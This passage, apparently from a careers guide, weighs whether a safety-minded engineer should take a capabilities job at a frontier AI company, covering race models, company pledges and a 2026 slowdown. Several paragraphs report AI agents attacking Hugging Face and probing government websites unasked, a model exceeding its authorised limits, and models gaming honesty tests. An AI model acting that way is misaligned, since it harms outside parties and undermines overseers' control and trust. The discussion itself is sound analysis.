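Even if our engineer's work does nothing for safety research, she might make her employer more careful. Defenders of the frontier companies similarly argue that if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for cautious people to be among the builders. They can test their models thoroughly, set standards that competitors feel pressed to match, tell governments what is happening and stop if the danger becomes too great. This influence would count towards *b*. It could even justify a job at a company that does net harm, if the employee reduces that harm by more than her work adds to it.

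### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Like Christiano, it thought safety researchers needed highly capable models to study, so it wanted an organisation that put safety first to train such models. If alignment proves easy, the company's work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. If it proves hard but solvable, the company finds safe ways to train powerful systems and shares them. If it proves practically impossible, the company collects the evidence and warns the world's institutions, so that they can prevent anyone from building such systems. A warning from a company that would lose billions by stopping might persuade people who ignore outside critics.

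The plan for the hopeless case is the hardest to carry out. Anthropic acknowledges that such a case might look hopeful until very powerful AI exists. One expert who answered 80,000 Hours said a careful team must notice when it has failed to make its system safe, which is much harder than trying to make it safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how one company might improve the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the strategy means building safe AI before somebody else builds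 unsafe AI, but he admits that it works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In a 2025 online debate, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that the job reduced existential risk on net, but that there was around a 25 per cent chance that it was "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful. If the job does good in the other 75 per cent of cases, its expected effect is positive only when the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good one. The employee also thought that capabilities work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world, so this defence depends almost entirely on which company the person works for.

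In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks even the best practices are far from adequate. If so, the harm from encouraging the race outweighs the benefit of better practices. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also raise standards, so the strategy does not require Anthropic to lead. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit for the job, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practices matter in recruitment.

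One expert in the consultation thought that conscientious people influence the field's culture for the better when they refuse capabilities jobs until there is a better plan for alignment, and that they lose this influence if they take such a job. One person's refusal may change little, but a well-known group of researchers who all refuse could make the jobs less respectable.

### Rival states and good faith between companies

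Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is one reason he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he accepts a slowdown only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and by making it harder to steal models or train copies on their answers.

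Those measures weaken the argument for capabilities work, because they preserve a lead without making anybody's AI stronger. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to leave room for reasonable precautions. Our engineer would also have to keep her methods from reaching the rival state. If a Chinese company copies her improvement six months later, she has brought both countries closer to general AI and hardly changed the gap between them. And a worried researcher in Beijing could use the same argument to justify speeding up Chinese AI.

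The expert in the consultation who wrote about keeping a genius insight secret cared less about which company led, and expected existential risk to depend mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI could deal with each other and the public in good faith. If these leading companies trusted one another, they might agree on norms and stop many smaller companies from doing something rash.

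The expert suggested that someone has done enough to justify a capabilities job if, without deception, they lower by 1 per cent one company's estimate of the probability that another will betray it. A 0.1 per cent reduction might be too little, and 10 per cent would be more than enough. The expert advised people who can't judge whether they are having this effect to stay out of capabilities research. Very few engineers could meet this standard, since they rarely deal with rival companies on their employer's behalf.

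Another expert in the consultation rejected the idea that the most safety-minded companies should hurry to reach general AI first and called people who act on it extremely irresponsible.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why each team in a race may take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

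A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A large μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

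Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its precautions, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Each win is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01*s*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster is now 1 percentage point higher, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. A team therefore gains by lowering its precautions as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams stop at 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

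With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the expected loss from the same cut is 0.002 instead of 0.005. The teams keep cutting until *s* is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Lower enmity has the opposite effect. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, an extra win is worth half as much to them, and neither gains anything by reducing safety. In general, *s* is μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

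The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, depending on what the teams know about capabilities.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because it shows teams when taking risks would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, but its level of precautions is only its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader takes precautions of 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it took more precautions,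 the runner-up could gain by taking fewer and overtaking it.

Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as the lower half of the table shows. More teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

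### What a careful team adds to the race

Suppose a third team joins a race between two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ and *e* at 1, and behaves as they do. Each team's precautions fall to a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. To undo this harm, the newcomer would have to reduce the enmity between all the teams from 1 to two-thirds. This supports the expert who put good faith first, since a new company that doesn't improve relations between its rivals adds to the risk by making the race more crowded.

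Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that always takes complete precautions, but their assumptions imply that it would win only about 4 per cent of the time. Its rivals would respond to the extra competition by reducing their precautions from 50 to 48 per cent. The overall chance of disaster would be 49.9 per cent, almost exactly what it was without the careful team. So a careful company can do little good merely by hoping to win. It has to change how the others behave, which is what Amodei says he is trying to do.

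The model leaves out several ways of doing that. In it, each team chooses its precautions once, and nobody can invent a safety method that slows development less. Customers don't avoid dangerous products, and no government punishes carelessness. One reader of the paper objected that developers need some kinds of safety to make an AI that works at all. The assumption that the winner takes everything also exaggerates the reward for being slightly ahead. But the model leaves out harms of entry too. A new company in the model doesn't make general AI arrive sooner, so it doesn't reduce the time available for safety research.

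Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and agreeing to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. Such an agreement needs a way to check that everyone keeps to it. Outside inspectors who verify precautions could therefore make the race safer, even though publishing each company's capabilities might make it more dangerous.

### Promises about staying behind and pausing

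A critical online essay claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, employees and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only second-best models. The critic says that Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and said they would have resigned years earlier if they had agreed with it. Outsiders can't determine what the leaders said in private.

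The public record shows that Anthropic held back at first. In 2023, it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between its model and the best public systems had narrowed. Insiders clearly changed what the company did, but they may have gained little time, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If Christiano was right that holding back ChatGPT would have gained only one to four weeks, releasing a similar product some months late probably gained less. By 2026, Amodei was defending the advantages of being in front.

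Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards. It made the promise later that year in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 it removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

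Worried executives had created the pledge, and they gave it up when competitors were close. The leader in the racing model behaves the same way when all competitors know one another's capabilities, taking precautions only in proportion to its lead. Without the worried executives, there might have been no pledge. But a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue.

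### Safety researchers who left

OpenAI had a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Two of its key members resigned in 2024, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), and said the company cared more about financial gain than about reducing the dangers of such systems. OpenAI then disbanded the team. The members were directly responsible for the problem and still couldn't get it the priority they wanted, so safety staff don't always have much influence over their employer.

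Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, resigned in February 2026. He said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and cited concerns about bioterrorism and other risks. His account is harder to interpret, because a team under pressure may still win many of the arguments.

Neither company visibly slowed down because of these resignations, but people who leave a company can still use what they learned there. 80,000 Hours cites Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Their experience at the frontier probably made them more credible, but they may not have needed capabilities jobs to get it, since both worked on governance or policy.

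### The slowdown of 2026

The strongest test of the influence argument came in the second half of 2026. In July, AI company staff published a letter on a website called Pacing the Frontier. That month, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, a swarm of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and drew wide attention to the danger, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

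Amodei linked to the staff letter and used its name for his plan, but he didn't say the letter had changed his mind. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and he feared that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. The letter may have made it easier for him to act, or he may have reached the same conclusion without it. Sam Altman said the subject had also been a main topic at OpenAI in the preceding weeks.

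Amodei had considered a slowdown pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed inspectors with the same access as employees, limits on progress agreed between companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the inspectors without waiting for anyone else.

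OpenAI promised to do the same, and a voluntary White House accord later recommended similar steps across the industry. This is the best example of a race to the top, since OpenAI would probably not have made the promise that month if Anthropic had not gone first. However, Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given its inspectors quite the access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

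Amodei had less success with the two governments whose help he needed most. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Musk suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

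In August, according to Axios, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Associated Press reported another pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions followed visible failures, so a company with no employees worried about extinction might have made them too, to avoid lawsuits, regulation or another embarrassing attack. Worried staff may have made the pauses longer, but no public evidence shows by how much.

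Anthropic's delay of its next model is better evidence of influence. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei said this period could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

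Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. In its stock market prospectus in October, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The commentator takes this as a sign that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

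The commentator also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay on pacing, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, though outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for safety.

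Without worried executives, Anthropic would probably have started training its next model in November. But Anthropic's six-week delay reduces existential risk much less than a six-week delay of the whole field would. Competitors continued to train models, and if one of them reaches dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone those capabilities at all. Competition from Anthropic may also have sped up the field by more than six weeks, in which case the delay offsets only part of that speedup.

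### Which employees have influence

Executives made nearly all the decisions that slowed development. They chose the release dates, admitted the inspectors and decided whether to keep the pause pledge. They also face the strongest commercial pressure, and a successor can reverse their decisions. Even a board with the power to dismiss executives may not be able to use it effectively. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, accusing him of a lack of candour. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days.

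Safety staff have less authority than executives but better access to evidence. They can find a dangerous behaviour before release and report it, but they can't force a delay if executives won't listen, as the Superalignment team discovered. A worried person in such a job may do a great deal of good without improving the company's models, so the influence of safety staff is a reason to take a safety job at a frontier company, and only indirectly a reason to take a capabilities job.

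Ordinary capability staff are hard to replace in large numbers, so they have considerable power when they act together. Their defence of Altman shows that they may use this power to protect a company's leadership as well as to restrain it. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI employees who objected publicly and privately to the company's political activities obtained clarifications and new commitments.

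*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power was growing faster than people's control over it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, some researchers questioned whether the companies should develop new models at all, and several employees feared that their leaders would put growth before safety. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that it could delay or withhold a model even at a commercial cost. Neither reply shows that the employees changed a decision.

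One expert in the consultation called employees part of an organisation's conscience. The expert advised them to spend at least 95 per cent of their working time doing the job well, because managers listen to criticism from high performers, and to use the rest to ask about the company's decisions and object when necessary. This is good advice for influencing an employer, but a capabilities researcher who follows it will gain that influence by speeding up AI. Another expert would recommend taking a capabilities job to press for safety only if the job is very senior.

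On the earlier illustrative figures, if about 1,800 people work on capabilities at Anthropic and each adds one in a million to existential risk every year, together they add 0.18 percentage points a year, as much harm as losing about nine weeks of time for safety research. To offset this, ordinary staff would together need enough influence to do as much good every year as a nine-week delay of general AI, beyond anything the executives would have done without them.

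Our engineer would be a junior member of that group. She could ask questions, sign a letter and resign publicly if the company broke an important promise, but so could a worried colleague on the safety team. If the company offers her only the capabilities job, then to justify taking it by her influence, she would have to expect to reach a senior position before the most dangerous systems arrive, and to be as worried then as she is now.

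## The skills safety research needs and where to learn them

Even if our engineer never influenced a decision at the company, she might take the capabilities job for what she would learn. If two years on a capability team made her a much better safety researcher, the improvement would count towards *b*. How much it counts depends on what safety researchers do, how much of that she could learn on a capability team, and whether she would ever leave.

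### What safety researchers do

Much of a safety researcher's week is like any other researcher's. In *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, Scott Emmons says he starts a typical day by reading papers, when he finds it easiest to concentrate, and then meets collaborators. He also programs, writes, advises undergraduates and reviews other people's papers. Another researcher in the same post switches between trying to make progress and asking whether the progress is real. He warns that writing code can feel productive even when it isn't very useful.

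The skills vary with the kind of work. Theorists try to state what would make a system safe and look for cases where a proposed method would fail. They need mathematics and a thorough knowledge of other people's arguments, but hardly any computing power.

Experimental researchers work directly with models to find dangers and ways of reducing them. A team that suspects a coding model of hiding its mistakes might give the model tasks it often fails, ask it to report on its work, and compare the report with what its code does. The team would then change the training and measure again. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes similar work, which involves training models, designing evaluations and building the software that experiments run on.

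Interpretability research takes linear algebra and a lot of engineering. Evaluators test what a model can do. To find out whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen, they have to decide with biologists what would count as real help. They also have to try hard to make the model succeed, because a low score may only mean that they prompted it badly. Security specialists protect the files that contain a trained model, since a thief could run a copy without its safeguards.

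Policy researchers work out what governments could require of AI companies and explain it to people with no technical background. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, lists the skills this takes, including knowing how agencies make rules, judging political timing, getting on with opponents and accepting partial wins.

### What employers look for

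MATS, a programme that pairs junior safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others in early 2024. The resulting paper, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (Jones and colleagues, 2024), sorts researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas that link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Amplifiers manage people and projects, and know enough about the research to do it well.

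Safety teams at frontier companies had long backlogs of experiments, so they most wanted experienced Iterators. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff needed Amplifiers more. Few employers wanted another Connector, since a small organisation usually forms around its founder's ideas. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that managers were that team's most important hire and that the report undervalued research engineers.

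These interviews show whom existing organisations would hire, who may not be the people who would most reduce the risk. One reader said that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. If Soares is right that alignment most needs years of conceptual work, employers' demand understates the need for theorists. Jones and colleagues saw few openings for theoretical research that doesn't build on current AI methods.

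MATS did another 23 interviews in late 2025. According to MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a major bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Even organisations with money turned promising candidates away because they could only take people who needed little guidance. They gave more weight to a reference from someone who had worked with the candidate than to credentials or publications. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar demand for people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk.

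80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of organisations working on general AI about hiring. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI. Working on a capability team would teach our engineer little that helps fill these gaps.

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) counted the skills that 80,000 Hours listed for AI safety and security vacancies on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. A vacancy could have more than one skill.

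| Employer | Vacancies | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Research 54%, policy 39%, software engineering 33% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The counts depend on which jobs the charity chose to list, and they leave out jobs that organisations fill without advertising. Still, they are some evidence that an engineer who wants to reduce risk at a frontier company should consider security work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that very few programmes train people for it.

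### How coding agents have changed what is scarce

Some teams at frontier companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. AI agents now write entire features. Senior engineers notice and correct an agent's poor designs, while juniors often accept them and end up with code that somebody has to rewrite. Organisations expected that they would need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

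Demand for Iterators may not last. Most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as agents take over running experiments day to day. The skill they found hardest to develop in people was research taste, the ability to pick a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance. The expected shift is a prediction, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

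The experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because people had already decided which failures the agents should fix and how to measure them.

Automating part of a job can also make the people who do the rest more valuable. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the example of radiologists in an interview with Qureshi (2026). They spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so software that does this well makes them perhaps 20 or 30 per cent more productive, and hospitals still want to hire them. Similarly, if coding takes up half of a safety researcher's week and agents can do all of it, she can run twice as many projects, and her judgement matters more until agents can replace that too.

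### What a capability team teaches

Capability and safety researchers share many skills. Both have to write reliable software, navigate a huge codebase, work out why a training run went wrong, and design experiments that distinguish one cause from another. *Research & Careers in Safety*, the final session of a MAIA safety course, teaches students to prioritise experiments by how much information they will yield, which is equally useful for making training cheaper. In its job listing for *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI asks for an understanding of frontier model research but says applicants need no experience in safety or alignment.

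The best evidence for starting out at a frontier company concerns the engineers who build safety methods into products. They have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, nobody can study this work outside a frontier company, and the companies fill these roles mainly from their own engineering staff. But an engineer could learn the company's systems in another job there, such as security, without making its models more capable.

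People on a capability team get less practice in distrusting good results. Suppose our engineer changes how a model is trained and its score on a mathematics test rises from 70 to 90. She checks whether the test questions were in the training data. If they weren't, the gain is probably real, and if it isn't, customers will soon complain.

Suppose a safety researcher raises a model's score on an honesty test from 70 to 90. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Users might not notice the difference until the model had a reason to deceive them. The researcher therefore has to imagine failures that nobody has seen yet and look for them. She also has to choose problems that matter for preventing a catastrophe, while a capability team can usually go by test scores and revenue. A capability researcher can learn to do these things, but her job rarely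 rewards her for it.

### "Building AI is what I am good at"

Some people defend capabilities work by appealing to comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other work to do it than somebody else would. Suppose our engineer could do 10 units of capabilities work a year or 4 units of safety work, and a colleague could do 6 units of capabilities work or 1 of safety work. If she takes a safety job and he takes a capabilities job, they produce 4 units of safety and 6 of capabilities. If they swap, they produce 1 unit of safety and 10 of capabilities. She is better at capabilities work than at safety work, but her comparative advantage is in safety, because she gives up 2.5 units of capabilities work for each unit of safety work, while he gives up 6.

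The argument also assumes that people want more of both products. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous should see a talent for capabilities research as a reason to avoid that work, since a more productive engineer would do more harm.

A better version of the argument is that she might be bad at safety research. To reverse the earlier comparison, she would have to be about a thirtieth as productive as average. That is unlikely for a strong engineer because the two fields share many skills. Jones and colleagues report that Iterators have almost always proved themselves in another field before AI safety, often as engineers.

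She might still lose motivation without a clear score to improve, or have poor judgement about which problems matter. She would learn more about this from a few months on a safety project than from her record in capabilities. If she turned out to be a better manager than researcher, she could do a lot of good in that role. In the discussion of their report, the MATS team estimated that one new manager lets an organisation hire five to ten more Iterators.

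### Learning at a frontier company first

One expert in the 80,000 Hours consultation thought that the skills a junior person gains in a capabilities job probably do more good than their work does harm, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful overall. The expert advised people early in their careers to take such a job if it interested and suited them better than the alternatives, but warned that people who are comfortable and keep getting promoted may never get around to the most important safety work.

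Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that an average safety researcher lowers the risk of catastrophe by 29 in a million each year and a capability researcher raises it by one in a million. If general AI is ten years away and our engineer could start as an average safety researcher now, she would lower the risk by 290 in a million over the ten years. If she spent the first two years in capabilities instead, she would have to learn enough there to be 26 per cent more productive in the remaining eight to do as much good. If general AI were five years away, she would have to be 69 per cent more productive in the remaining three. Nearly all of the loss comes from the two years of safety work she would miss rather than from the harm she would do in capabilities.

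But our engineer has no safety offer, so she has to compare ways of getting one. Suppose she could spend the next two years at a company that doesn't push the frontier, with a 50 per cent chance of moving to safety research afterwards. If the move fails, she stays in a job that has no effect on AI risk. To do as much good by joining the capability team, she would need about a 53 per cent chance of moving from there. This assumes that she would otherwise stay in capabilities for the remaining eight years, and that she would be equally productive in safety after either job. For an ordinary engineer, the chance of moving therefore matters far more than the harm she does while she learns. One of the 100 best researchers, who adds 50 in a million to the risk each year, would need a chance of over 97 per cent.

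The training also has to end early enough to be useful. Todd told Qureshi that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60 per cent chance that AI systems would automate AI research by the end of 2028. If our engineer started now, she would finish her two years of training at about that date. Todd doesn't think everyone should plan for the earliest possible date, since people differ in how much they can do now and how much they could do later.

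### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

In 2023, *Should you work at a leading AI lab* said that the biggest effect of such a job for someone early in their career was probably career capital, the skills, reputation and contacts that let a person do more good later. It said that beginners were likely to have hardly any direct effect, good or bad, and that many junior capability roles would do no harm. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety. But it advised readers not to work on making very large models more efficient to train, which is our engineer's job, unless they felt "awesome" about the company as a force for good.

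In its revised article, 80,000 Hours (2024) extends the warning to the vast majority of jobs at frontier companies, including sales, human resources and operations. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structures enough to feel very good about helping it succeed. The 2023 version listed the chance to shape a company's approach as an advantage of working there, but the new version says this should probably not be a big reason to take the job.

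80,000 Hours still says in its current article that working at a frontier company gives many people some of the best career capital they can get for AI safety work. But it now describes several drawbacks besides the risk that employees' views will change. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who owns shares in a company they oversee. Pay that rewards people for staying can also make it hard to leave.

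In a footnote, the charity considers whether someone should take a slightly harmful job to do more good later. It is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it advises readers to try hard to build career capital elsewhere. But it thinks a rule against ever taking a job that might cause harm would be too extreme.

Zvi Mowshowitz had made a stronger objection before the revision. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he called it indefensible for someone who shares his view of the danger to build the technology for career capital or influence. He said that if you do this, you are "just fooling yourself". He thought that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people were pushing the frontier in dangerous ways, and that almost any other company using AI could teach similar skills while contributing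 orders of magnitude less to the problem. He considered jobs on genuine safety teams acceptable, and thought people could reasonably consider a job at Anthropic if they investigated the company themselves and were ready to leave immediately.

Wiblin replied that the question was complicated, and that some people whose advice his organisation normally trusts think it's insane to turn down almost any role at a leading company. Their opinion is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it isn't an answer to Mowshowitz's point that engineers can learn elsewhere.

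If Mowshowitz's count of 2,000 capability researchers is right, rather than the 10,000 assumed earlier, each would add more to the risk, five in a million every year. Our engineer would then need a 61 per cent chance of moving to safety work instead of 53 per cent. Mowshowitz's argument is weaker for skills that only frontier companies can teach, such as building safety methods into their products.

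Mowshowitz also doubts that a famous employer's name helps much, because skilled people can get into the right places by building things. The evidence on hiring partly supports him, since safety organisations care more about references from colleagues they trust than about credentials. But a frontier company, particularly its safety team, is a good place to meet such colleagues.

### Two years on each route

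There seem to be no published figures on how many people move from capability teams to safety research. The best data are for fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS report that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and 10 per cent founded safety organisations. Another compilation suggests about 80 per cent across several programmes, though its author gave several reasons to doubt the number.

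Such a high rate probably can't continue. The review forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80 per cent of them got new full-time safety jobs, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 workers in a year, more than the roughly 1,375 it had by the earlier estimate. That estimate leaves out many people, and some fellows attend more than one programme or already work in the field. But at the growth rate given earlier, the field would add only about 290 to 410 people a year. The MATS figure is also weak evidence of what the programme adds, since MATS selects people who already want to do safety work and are good at it.

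The table compares the routes over two years for an engineer who already knows how to train models. Apart from the fellowship figure, the entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Route | Skills gained | Chance of safety work afterwards | Contribution to capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability team at a frontier company | Large-scale training and production code, but little practice in looking for dangerous failures | Unknown; transfers are possible, but promotion encourages people to stay | About 2 in a million added risk, more if her methods spread |
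| Safety team at the same company | Much of the same engineering, plus testing and fixing dangerous behaviour | High; she is already doing it | Usually small, though safer models are also more useful |
| Nonprofit or government institute | Evaluations, independent judgement and often policy, with less access to frontier systems | High; she is already doing it | Very small |
| Fellowship, then a job | A supervised project and a mentor's reference | About 80% for early MATS alumni, probably lower now | Very small |
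| Doctorate | Independent research and depth in one subject, with the degree unfinished after two years | Unknown; depends on topic and supervisor | Small unless she publishes a method that removes a bottleneck |
| AI company behind the frontier | Software engineering and applied machine learning | Unknown; easier if she does safety projects as well | Small |

For someone considering a capabilities job, a safety team at the same company looks like the best place to build skills if it will hire them, because they would learn the company's systems while practising safety research. A nonprofit or government institute is better for someone who wants to judge AI companies independently. A doctorate suits long theoretical work, but it is a poor choice for someone who expects general AI within a few years.

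A fellowship would give our engineer much of what she lacks, but many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. If she applied to ten programmes, with an independent 3 per cent chance at each, she would have a 26 per cent chance of getting into at least one. Her real chance could be higher, because she already has technical experience and a candidate who doesn't suit one programme may suit another. If they all reject her, she could work for a company behind the frontier, do safety projects in her spare time and publish them. The leaders who answered the 80,000 Hours survey strongly recommended making work public, since it shows employers what an applicant can do.

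She should also ask the frontier company about its safety team before deciding. The expert in the 80,000 Hours consultation who favoured learning at such companies thought that people could often shift a job towards safety projects. But 80,000 Hours has also heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. Our engineer could ask how many people have moved from her prospective team to the safety team in the past two years. If the company can't name any, she should not count on making that move herself.

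## Whether self-interest explains concern about AI and careers in safety

Many of the people who recommend safety research are good at computing or mathematics, so a critic may suspect they are recommending the work they enjoy. Dylan Matthews raised this suspicion in his Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He had attended a conference of effective altruists, people who use evidence to work out how to do the most good. He knew them mainly for their work on global poverty and animal welfare, but several told him poverty was a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. He admitted he might be overgeneralising, but he thought people with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that "the best way to save the world" was research in their own subject.

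The strongest version of the charge is that self-interest biases people who are sincere. The evidence about which of the world's problems matters most is poor, so people have a lot of freedom in choosing one. A programmer who decides that malaria matters most can contribute mainly money, whereas one who decides that AI matters most becomes one of the few people with the skills to save humanity. Some programmers will lean towards AI without noticing why, meet others who have done the same, and treat their agreement as confirmation. Concern about AI could then be sincere and widespread even if AI were harmless, and people who share it would overestimate both *h*, the harm our engineer would do by speeding up AI, and *s*, the good she would do in safety research.

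### How motivated reasoning works

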